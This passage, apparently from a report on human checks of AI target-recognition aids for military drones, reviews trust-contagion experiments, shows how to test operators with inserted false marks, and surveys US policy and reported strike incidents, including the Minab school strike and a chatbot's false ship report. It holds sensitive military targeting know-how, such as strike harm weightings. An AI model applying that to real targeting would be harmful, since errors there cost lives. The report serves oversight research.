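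*System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009) became the usual reference for how errors in one aid affect trust in the others. Rice, Winter and colleagues report in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (2016) that the study's aids were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable, that its sample was small, and that the unreliable aid made up half of the system. An operator with only two aids has good reason to doubt the whole station if one is unreliable.

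In 2010, Rice and Geels therefore used four gauges, three with perfect aids and one with an imperfect aid. They also removed the second task and had the faulty aid miss failures instead of giving false alarms, but distrust still spread to the other aids. *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011) reports a four-gauge experiment with aids that were 70% or 100% reliable. Information about the aids and feedback on performance improved people's overall results, but how often they agreed with each aid showed that they still largely treated the aids as a single system.

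*Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects* (Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark, 2013) used eight gauges, each with its own aid. The first aid was either perfect or 70% reliable, with errors that were all false alarms or all misses, and the other seven were perfect. *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013) reports that both kinds of error spread distrust to the perfect aids. False alarms spread more distrust than misses did, and weakened both compliance with the perfect aids' alerts and reliance on their silence.

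The eight-gauge result is surprising if people average the aids' records. One 70% aid among eight lowers the average only to about 96%, compared with 85% for one among two. People may give obvious errors more weight than an average would, which could also explain why false alarms spread more distrust than misses do.

All of these aids watched gauges, which people can check more quickly and reliably than a tank in a drone picture.

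### Surveys about aircraft and rental cars

Rice and colleagues tested whether distrust spreads to devices that people have never used. In one survey, 94 Americans imagined a flight, and in another, 120 imagined a trip in a rental car. In each survey, some people, chosen at random, also imagined a failure (oxygen masks that dropped by mistake, or a faulty fuel warning light). Everyone then rated their trust in the masks or the warning light and in four other devices, such as the autopilot or the brakes.

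Average trust in the five devices was lower after the failure, by about 1.5 standard deviations for the aircraft and 1.4 for the car. These figures overstate the loss of trust in the other devices, because the average includes the one that failed. Some of that loss may also be justified, since a passenger who learns that the oxygen masks malfunctioned has some reason to wonder how well the airline maintains everything else.

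People who said they felt more negative when automation fails lost more trust in the other devices. These feelings explained 21% of the variance in lost trust for the aircraft and 18% for the car. Age, gender, education and the other personal factors did not help predict it. The researchers suggest that contagion may be more emotional than rational, but the surveys didn't measure behavior.

### Four UAVs with target recognition

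*Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents* (Walliser, de Visser and Shaw, 2016) reports the experiment closest to the case of an operator who judges tanks from four UAVs. It also found that errors in one aid affected trust in the others. Software on each UAV identified targets as enemy or friendly. *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022) appears to describe the same experiment in more detail. The 161 students could accept the software's answer without looking at the target, or view a photograph of it for up to 2.5 seconds.

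For some students, all four aids were perfect. For the others, the aid on UAV 1 was 70% accurate and the rest were perfect. In half of the conditions, students were told each aid's accuracy in advance and received feedback after every response.

Students who had a faulty aid but no such information trusted all four UAVs about equally and checked them about equally often. This fits system-wide trust, but it could also mean that they never worked out which aid was at fault. Without feedback, they could discover an error only by recognising the target in the photograph.

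The informed students are a better test because they knew that UAV 1 had the faulty aid, so ignorance of which aid was faulty can't explain any loss of trust in the others. Their trust ratings followed the aids' real accuracy more closely. But Walliser and colleagues report that when one aid was inaccurate, informed students still rated the perfect aids as less trustworthy. They were also more likely to check the software's answers, spent longer checking and were less accurate.

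The information also helped performance less than trust. In their review, Du and colleagues credit it with better performance, but Shaw reports that students with a faulty aid did only slightly better when they had the information. Because the students got accuracy figures and feedback together, the experiment can't show which improved their trust ratings.

Lopez and colleagues also count an experiment by Foroughi and colleagues as evidence of contagion, because people watched its three automated displays about equally even though some were more reliable than others.

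### Two drones with different reliability

In a master's thesis at Old Dominion University, *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, Jackson (2026) tested whether errors in one aid affect trust in others. Participants monitored two drones on their way to goal locations while managing a separate automated aid for avoiding collisions. Jackson compared drone reliabilities of 60% and 90%, and compared errors that were mainly false alarms with errors that were mainly misses.

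People trusted and used a perfectly reliable drone less when they also had a low-reliability one. This extends the gauge results to drones and to a busier task, but the drones were navigating, not recognising targets. As in Keller and Rice's experiment, there were only two main components, so the low-reliability drone was half of what people saw.

### Swarms

A *swarm* is a group of robots that coordinate by responding to their neighbours. In *Exploring the Effects of Swarm Degradations on Trustworthiness Perceptions, Reliance Intentions* (Hamdan, Capiola and colleagues, 2021), 23 people each supervised a simulated swarm of 256 robots as it searched for targets. One minute into each three-minute trial, between 5% and 50% of the robots degraded. The participant could then change the swarm's direction once.

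The share of degraded robots had no significant effect on trust or behaviour, but the averages mostly moved in the expected direction. The average trustworthiness rating was 3.67 out of 5 with 5% of the robots degraded and 3.09 with 50%. The pandemic had cut recruitment short, and the researchers acknowledge that the sample was too small.

Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues (2024) did find an effect in a later online study, *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms*. People were less willing to rely on swarms with more degraded robots, even after the analysis accounted for how many targets each swarm had found. They also thought these swarms were less efficient at finding targets and exploring the terrain.

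Capiola and colleagues interpret this as system-wide trust, but people judged the swarm as a whole, so the study can't show whether they distrusted the members that still worked. Robots in a swarm also depend on one another, because each responds to its neighbours. A swarm that has lost half its members may find as many targets now but cope less well with the next loss, which is a good reason to trust it less. Four UAVs with separate routes and image queues don't depend on one another like this.

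### Fighter pilots

The main evidence against distrust spreading from one aid to the others comes from *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?*, an experiment by Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory and colleagues. Dolan (2024) describes the experiment in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*. Thirteen experienced fighter pilots, some retired, sat in a realistic cockpit simulator. In each of six scenarios, they watched four UAVs for errors, reported anything unusual and chose one UAV to strike a ground target. In four of the scenarios, one of the UAVs was unreliable.

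An unreliable UAV did not significantly reduce the pilots' trust in the reliable ones, but it did raise the pilots' workload. Lyons called the work "just one study, with a pretty small sample size".

With 13 people, a simple comparison of each person's trust under two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.85 standard deviations. The study could therefore have missed a moderate amount of contagion. The task may also have prevented contagion, because pilots who have to report errors and then choose one UAV for a strike must compare the UAVs. An operator who works through a single queue of pictures can do the job without noticing which UAV took each one.

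### Why the results conflict

| Experiment | Components | Faulty component | Did distrust spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Moray | Plant subsystems | 1 of 3 | No |
| Keller and Rice | Gauge aids | 1 of 2 | Yes |
| Rice and Geels | Gauge aids | 1 of 4 | Yes |
| Geels-Blair and colleagues | Gauge aids | 1 of 8 | Yes |
| Walliser and colleagues | UAVs with target recognition | 1 of 4 | Yes |
| Jackson | Drones | 1 of 2 | Yes |
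| Lyons and colleagues | UAVs | 1 of 4 | Not significantly |

The share of faulty aids doesn't explain the conflicting results. Distrust spread from one faulty aid in eight among people watching gauges, and from one in four among students supervising four UAVs. It didn't clearly spread among the pilots, who also had one faulty UAV in four. A smaller share might still reduce how much distrust spreads, but researchers would have to vary the share while keeping the task the same to find out.

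Expertise is a more plausible explanation, since pilots have practice in judging separate systems. But no students did the pilots' task, so its realism or instructions could equally explain the difference. Time with the system may also matter. Lopez and colleagues point out that only three experiments on this subject, including both of Lee and Moray's, lasted several days, and that these were among the few to find component-specific trust. Most others gave people less than an hour, which leaves little time to learn how reliable each of four aids is.

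Lopez and colleagues also suggest that people judge aids separately when they are free to decide how to use them, but treat them as one when they are short of time or have a second task. The evidence for this is mixed. Rice and Geels found that errors in one aid affected trust in the others even without a second task, while the pilots showed no clear effect of this kind despite having a demanding job.

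### What contagion costs

Suppose four UAVs each produce one mark a minute and a check takes 12 seconds. The operator always checks the faulty aid's marks. If marks arrive at random, the queueing formula used earlier for checks gives these results:

| Sound aids' marks that the operator checks | Time spent checking per minute | Average wait before a check |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 s | 1.5 s |
| A third | 24 s | 4 s |
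| All | 48 s | 24 s |

An operator who distrusted all four aids would spend 36 more seconds of every minute checking their marks, which would leave 12 seconds for messages and routes. The operator would also be slower to check the faulty aid's marks, which most need checking.

Extra checks can also introduce errors. If the three reliable aids mark 180 real targets in an hour, and the operator wrongly rejects 10% of the real targets they check, checking every mark would lose 18 targets that the aids had found.

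The harm is different when the operator can't check every mark. Suppose the four UAVs together produce six marks a minute and the operator can check only three. An operator who starts with the faulty aid can check all 90 of its marks each hour and some of the others. One who spreads the checks evenly would leave 45 of the faulty aid's marks unchecked each hour and, if 30% of those are wrong, would accept or ignore 13 or 14 wrong marks.

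These examples assume that the other three aids are perfect, as they were in most of the experiments, but real aids make errors. Given the harms assumed earlier for a strike, a mark is worth checking even if the aid is right 99% of the time, so an operator should check every mark that could lead to a strike, whether or not another aid has failed. Contagion wastes time mainly on decisions with less at stake, such as where to point a camera.

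### Remedies that researchers have tested

The best-supported remedy for contagion, where errors in one aid affect trust in the others, is telling people how accurate each aid is. This improved overall results in the gauge experiments and brought trust closer to the aids' real accuracy in the experiment with four UAVs, but it did not eliminate contagion in either.

Making the vehicles look different does not seem to be enough to stop errors in one from affecting trust in the others. In an experiment by Kluck and colleagues (2018), which Lopez and colleagues describe, half of the participants identified targets with four similar UAVs, and the other half with UAVs that differed in colour, wing shape and size. Trust ratings and compliance indicated system-wide trust in both groups. Lyons and colleagues gave some UAVs different names and supposed capabilities, which also made no significant difference,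 but their pilots showed little contagion in the first place.

Lopez and colleagues had 82 students set the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home, by hand or with a voice assistant. Some students had one assistant for the whole house, and others had a different assistant, with its own voice, for each room. All the lights worked perfectly for the first 12 trials. For the next 48, the living-room automation was 60% reliable.

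| Average trust out of 100 | One voice: before → after | Four voices: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Living room (faulty) | 47 → 21 | 45 → 24 |
| Other three rooms | 46 → 65 | 45 → 42 |

Lopez and colleagues conclude that separate voices encouraged component-specific trust, because trust in the other rooms changed only among students with one voice. But that trust rose, perhaps because the perfectly reliable rooms looked better beside the faulty one. Students with four voices ended up trusting the three reliable rooms less than students with one voice did. The number of voices had no significant effect on how students used the automation. These results are weak support for giving four UAVs four voices, particularly since the students had no time pressure and nothing to lose by making mistakes.

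### Remedies that still need a test

Rice and colleagues propose training operators to recognise contagion and redesigning displays to show which systems are independent, but they did not test either idea. Training could also teach operators never to generalise from one aid to the others, and they would then keep trusting the other three aids when a fault in shared software affected all four.

A display could show which components the aids share and, once someone has found the cause of an error, which other UAVs it affects. It would flag marks from only one UAV if the cause was a dirty lens, but from every UAV over snow if the cause was software that fails on snow. A test of such a display should include both independent and shared faults, because an operator who never generalises from one aid's error to the others would look perfect if all the faults were independent.

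When nobody knows why an aid is making errors, the station could show each aid's recent record beside its marks, such as "UAV 1: 7 of 10 correct" and "UAV 2: 10 of 10 correct". Operators would then not have to remember four records while answering messages. But the station could count correct marks only after the results were confirmed, and the experiment with four UAVs suggests that some distrust would spread to the other aids even if the figures were accurate.

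## How to test whether the human check works

A human check protects people only if the operator rejects wrong advice much more often than right advice. The most direct test is to insert errors into the aid's output and count how many the operator approves. Trust ratings can't show whether the operator tells wrong advice from right. Approval logs from real missions usually can't either, because nobody knows which approved advice was wrong.

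### The procedure

1. Match the test to a real shift: how common targets are, how often the aid errs, how many images and messages arrive per minute, and how long the operator has for each.
2. Have operators judge images without the aid, under the same load. Use different images for the aided session and swap the two sets between operators, so that nobody judges a picture they remember.
3. Run the aid with inserted errors of both kinds. For a false alarm, put a box on a friendly tank or a farm truck. For a miss, remove the box from a real target.
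4. Record separately how often operators accept right marks, accept wrong marks, find unmarked targets and report targets that aren't there.
5. Log whether the operator opened each picture, how long it stayed on the screen and, with eye tracking, how long they looked at the object. Count unopened pictures separately.
6. Repeat the test in the last hour of a shift.

Comparing the aided session with the unaided one shows how the aid affects operators' decisions. Suppose operators recognise 17 of 20 friendly tanks as friendly without the aid, but reject the aid's label for only 13 of 20 when it has boxed them as enemies. Three of the seven wrong approvals probably come from tanks that people can't identify in these pictures, and four from the aid's influence. More training in tank recognition might prevent the first three errors but not the other four.

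The inserted errors should resemble those the aid makes in the field, including the clusters of errors over snow or jungle. If every false mark is on an obvious farm truck, the test will overstate how well the operator catches errors. Operators should know that tests happen but not when, since people are likely to check more carefully when they know they are being tested. Recorded missions in a simulator are the safest setting. On a live station, the software would have to block any strike on an inserted mark.

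The late session matters because a short test can miss a decline in accuracy. In the study by Wohleber et al., students with the poorer aid became less accurate only after about 45 minutes. Half of the operators should do the late session first and the other session on a later day. Otherwise, practice with the test could hide the effect of fatigue.

### Why overall agreement says little

Suppose the aid makes 100 recommendations, 20 of them wrong, and the operator accepts 93% of the right ones and 35% of the wrong ones, as students did with true and false alerts about the hard-to-read gauge. On average, the operator approves 74.4 right recommendations and 7 wrong ones, so about 9% of approvals (7 of 81.4) are wrong.

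| Operator | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Overall agreement | Wrong approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks imperfectly | 93% | 35% | 81% | 7 |
| Approves 81% at random | 81% | 81% | 81% | 16 |
| Never errs | 100% | 0% | 80% | 0 |

A supervisor who saw only the agreement rate could not tell these operators apart, even though one approves 16 wrong recommendations and another approves none.

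This check is still worth a lot even though it lets seven errors through. With the harms assumed earlier for a strike (1 unit for a check, 50 for a missed target and 1,000 for hitting the wrong object), stopping 13 wrong strikes avoids 13,000 units of harm. Wrongly rejecting 5.6 real targets adds 280 units, and the checks add 100.

If only two of the 100 recommendations were wrong and the operator accepted the same shares of correct and wrong ones as before, less than 1% of approvals would be wrong. But people may check a very accurate aid's advice less closely, so an evaluator can't assume that an operator who accepts 35% of wrong recommendations when errors are common will do the same when they are rare.

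### How many errors to insert

An operator who approves no wrong marks in a short test may still approve some in the field. If the true rate of accepting them is *p*, the chance of seeing no accepted error in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the test can't reasonably rule out:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

| Wrong marks inserted, none accepted | True acceptance rate could still be |
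|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An operator who rejects all 60 wrong marks in a test could still have a true rate of accepting wrong marks as high as about 5%. At that rate, a station that handled 10,000 recommendations, 1,000 of them wrong, would approve about 50 wrong ones. If the operator accepts one of the 60, the upper limit rises to almost 8%. Testing for missed targets takes another 60 trials, because an operator who is good at rejecting false marks may be poor at finding unmarked targets.

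Comparing two sessions requires many more wrong marks. An evaluator would need about 170 in each session to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrong approvals from 35% early in a shift to 50% at the end.

The test needs a realistic error rate, but collecting 60 errors may then take hours. At six recommendations a minute, it takes 50 minutes (300 recommendations) if 20% are wrong, and more than eight hours (3,000 recommendations) if 2% are wrong. Raising the error rate saves time, but it probably makes operators more suspicious than they would be on a normal shift, so the check looks more effective than it is. A sensible compromise is to start with a short test that has many errors. If operators accept a third of the wrong recommendations even then, the station has a problem. If they do well, the evaluator can insert occasional errors over weeks of ordinary simulator shifts.

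Pooling results from several operators is another way to get enough trials, but it can hide a careless operator. If ten operators judge six wrong marks each, one who normally accepts 20% of wrong marks has a 26% chance of accepting none of the six.

A good test result applies only to conditions like those in the test. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that nobody can reliably predict how AI systems will behave outside their training conditions. The evaluator should repeat the test if the aid moves from desert to snow or its supplier retrains it.

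### What US policy requires

The Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over weapons, but US policy gives no error rate to test against. ARI argues in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that federal law doesn't clearly stop an AI-enabled weapon from selecting and killing a person without real human control. It is also uncertain which systems the policy covers. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

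Members of Congress have tried to turn the policy into law. Senators introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* in June. In July, the Arms Control Association reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) that a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons. That month, two Democrats and a Republican in the House introduced another bill. It would require commanders and operators to retain "appropriate levels of human judgment" over lethal force, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs in *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

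That wording would make the standard binding but not measurable, because an operator who clicked "Authorize" on every red box would still be a human decision-maker in the loop. A commander could make "appropriate" testable by setting a limit, such as requiring that operators accept no more than 5% of wrong marks at the station's normal workload.

Responsibility for such limits may soon shift. In autumn 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to oversee drones and AI. Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that the Pentagon had set deadlines for planning it.

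### How many targets, and how long for each

The number of targets in the Iran war is much better documented than the time people spent checking them. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the total rose from more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours to 13,000 within a month. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) cites Reuters for a similar figure of 13,500 US strikes, almost all supported by Maven.

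These counts are of strikes, not software recommendations. Military Times, citing The Washington Post, reports that Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates on the first day, while The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports roughly 1,000 suggested targets. Neither account gives the number that people rejected.

The time available to review each target depends on how many people review them and when they start. For a thousand targets in a day, one reviewer working all 24 hours would have about 86 seconds per target, while fifty reviewers working 12 hours each would have 36 minutes. Reviewers can also start days earlier, which would give them more time.

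Accounts of the actual review times conflict:

- Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes the normal practice for targets chosen in advance. Human reviewers look at them again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike.
- Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which officials said that Maven had cut the work of building and vetting target lists from hours to minutes.
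- Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former US official, told O'Connor that the time for review was "exceedingly small", without giving a figure.

A few minutes may be plenty of time to recognise a tank but far too little to establish what a building is used for. The Lemkin Institute argues that a 20-second assessment is not meaningful control over targeting, partly because it leaves no time to consider how circumstances might change. The students in Wohleber et al.'s tank simulator also had 20 seconds, but they only had to compare shapes in a single picture.

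### Reported failures of the human check

Press reports use "AI" for several kinds of software, only some of which resemble a target recognition aid. An operator can check the aid's red box against the picture it marks, but to check a language model's summary, a reader has to find and open the documents behind it.

The false report about a Chinese ship involved a language model. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, September 2026) describes how, that spring, the ship was reported to be in the Middle East carrying parts of a nuclear weapons programme. The US military began planning a response. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) attributes the error to an analyst who had asked a chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest. Military planes were already in the air when someone discovered the mistake, according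 to *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* (Keating, 2026).

This account depends on CNN's unnamed sources. If it is accurate, the human check failed when the report went out but worked later, before anyone boarded the ship. The incident is a reason to be wary of confident summaries, but it is weak evidence of how well operators judge marked images.

The strike on a school in Minab is harder to classify. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian city and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. EconoTimes reports in *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) that a UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the US airstrike was a war crime. US officials have told reporters that American forces were involved, but the Pentagon had not released its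 inquiry as of late November.

Several accounts agree that the intelligence was out of date. The Decoder, summarising the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a tool that was not linked to the official target database. People reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the record. Extra reviewers add little protection if they all rely on the same outdated entry.

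AI's role is still in dispute. Albergotti's sources blame the people who compiled the target list over many years, and think AI would have been unlikely to make the mistake. The officials in Bloomberg's investigation, as Erfan summarises it, named overreliance on AI as one of several causes, along with old intelligence and staff cuts. Some staff at US Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, but it didn't. Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

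If those staff did expect a warning, they were taking the lack of one as reassurance. None of these accounts describes image recognition software mistaking the school for a military building, so a test with false boxes on tanks would not have found this weakness. A test for such a system should also include targets with outdated records, to see whether anyone notices.

Since the strike, Central Command has tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Palantir has since added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. These could catch errors like the one at Minab, but reviewers might look less closely when the software flags nothing. The same kind of test could measure both effects.

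In *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, Turse (2026) reports that the Pentagon cut key civilian protection staff and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. According to Erfan's summary, the Central Command team was cut from ten people to one. No civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

The clearest public case involving image recognition is still the 2019 strike during the Baghdadi raid. Shabibi also studied Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven in December 2017. Civilian harm rose afterwards, and he found no evidence that the software had reduced it. But the number of strikes that used Maven is secret, so we can't rule out other causes for the rise, such as a change in where or how often US forces attacked.

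### Real protection or a formality?

Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, has said humans make the final decisions on strikes, according to CFR's *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran*. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a human made the final decision at Minab too. Both statements could be true even if the person approved the target without studying it.

Those who think a human check adds protection argue that people notice things software can't. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, gives the example of a child crouching by a road, who could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. A soldier can use context to judge which. Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, also describes how this judgment can fail. In 2009, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated an enemy position, and he authorised fire that wounded two of his own Rangers.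 Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions might have helped, but he would still leave the decision to a person.

Keating cites Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a warning of an American missile launch to be false. Students in several of the experiments also caught more than half of an aid's errors.

Critics say that human approval can become a formality. On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses warned human approval may not be enough to ensure control. The witness list in the commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) includes Feldstein and staff of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, but nobody from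 the Pentagon or a supplier. The testimony is informed opinion and does not measure how often operators approve errors.

The most specific allegation concerns Lavender, software that the Israeli military used to identify suspected members of Hamas. Keating cites a report by the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* that personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for its decisions, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time. At that error rate, 10% of approvals would be wrong if reviewers approved everything, compared with about 4% if they accepted 93% of right recommendations and 35% of wrong ones. Even this imperfect check would have prevented most of the errors, so the allegation, if true, describes a serious loss of protection.

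Such failures can happen without automation. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed human error. The test therefore needs an unaided session, so that operators using the aid can be compared fairly with people working without it.

Both sides could be right about different stations. None of these accounts gives the share of wrong recommendations that military reviewers reject. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards". Finding out what each strike hit would also give evaluators the realistic errors and error rates they need for a test.

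### How far the laboratory results carry over

Several features of the experiments make their results uncertain guides to combat, and they don't all bias the results in the same direction.

| Laboratory condition | Difference in real use | Likely bias in the laboratory results |
|---|---|---|
| Students | Trained operators recognise targets better | Too many wrong marks accepted |
| Frequent targets | Operators may search for hours and find nothing | Too many unmarked targets found |
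| Frequent errors by the aid | A good aid seldom errs | Too much checking |
| Quick feedback in many studies | The truth may come days later or never | Operators judge the aid's accuracy too well |
| Sessions of an hour or two | Shifts are longer | Too little fatigue |
| No lives at stake | A mistake can kill | Unclear |

Training probably helps most when skill is enough to identify the target, as it may have been for the West Point cadets who identified aircraft. It may not help operators judge how good the aid is, since the qualified Army drone operators barely distinguished a good system from a poor one.

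Because rare targets lower the PPV, operators might reject more false marks than students do, but also more real ones.

High stakes could make operators check more carefully. Participants in the experiments by Holbrook and colleagues showed some caution about killing even though the missile was imaginary. But an operator who fears that a missed launcher will kill friendly troops might approve a doubtful mark more readily. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the mission, so an evaluator should test both a routine search and a scenario in which friendly troops are under attack.
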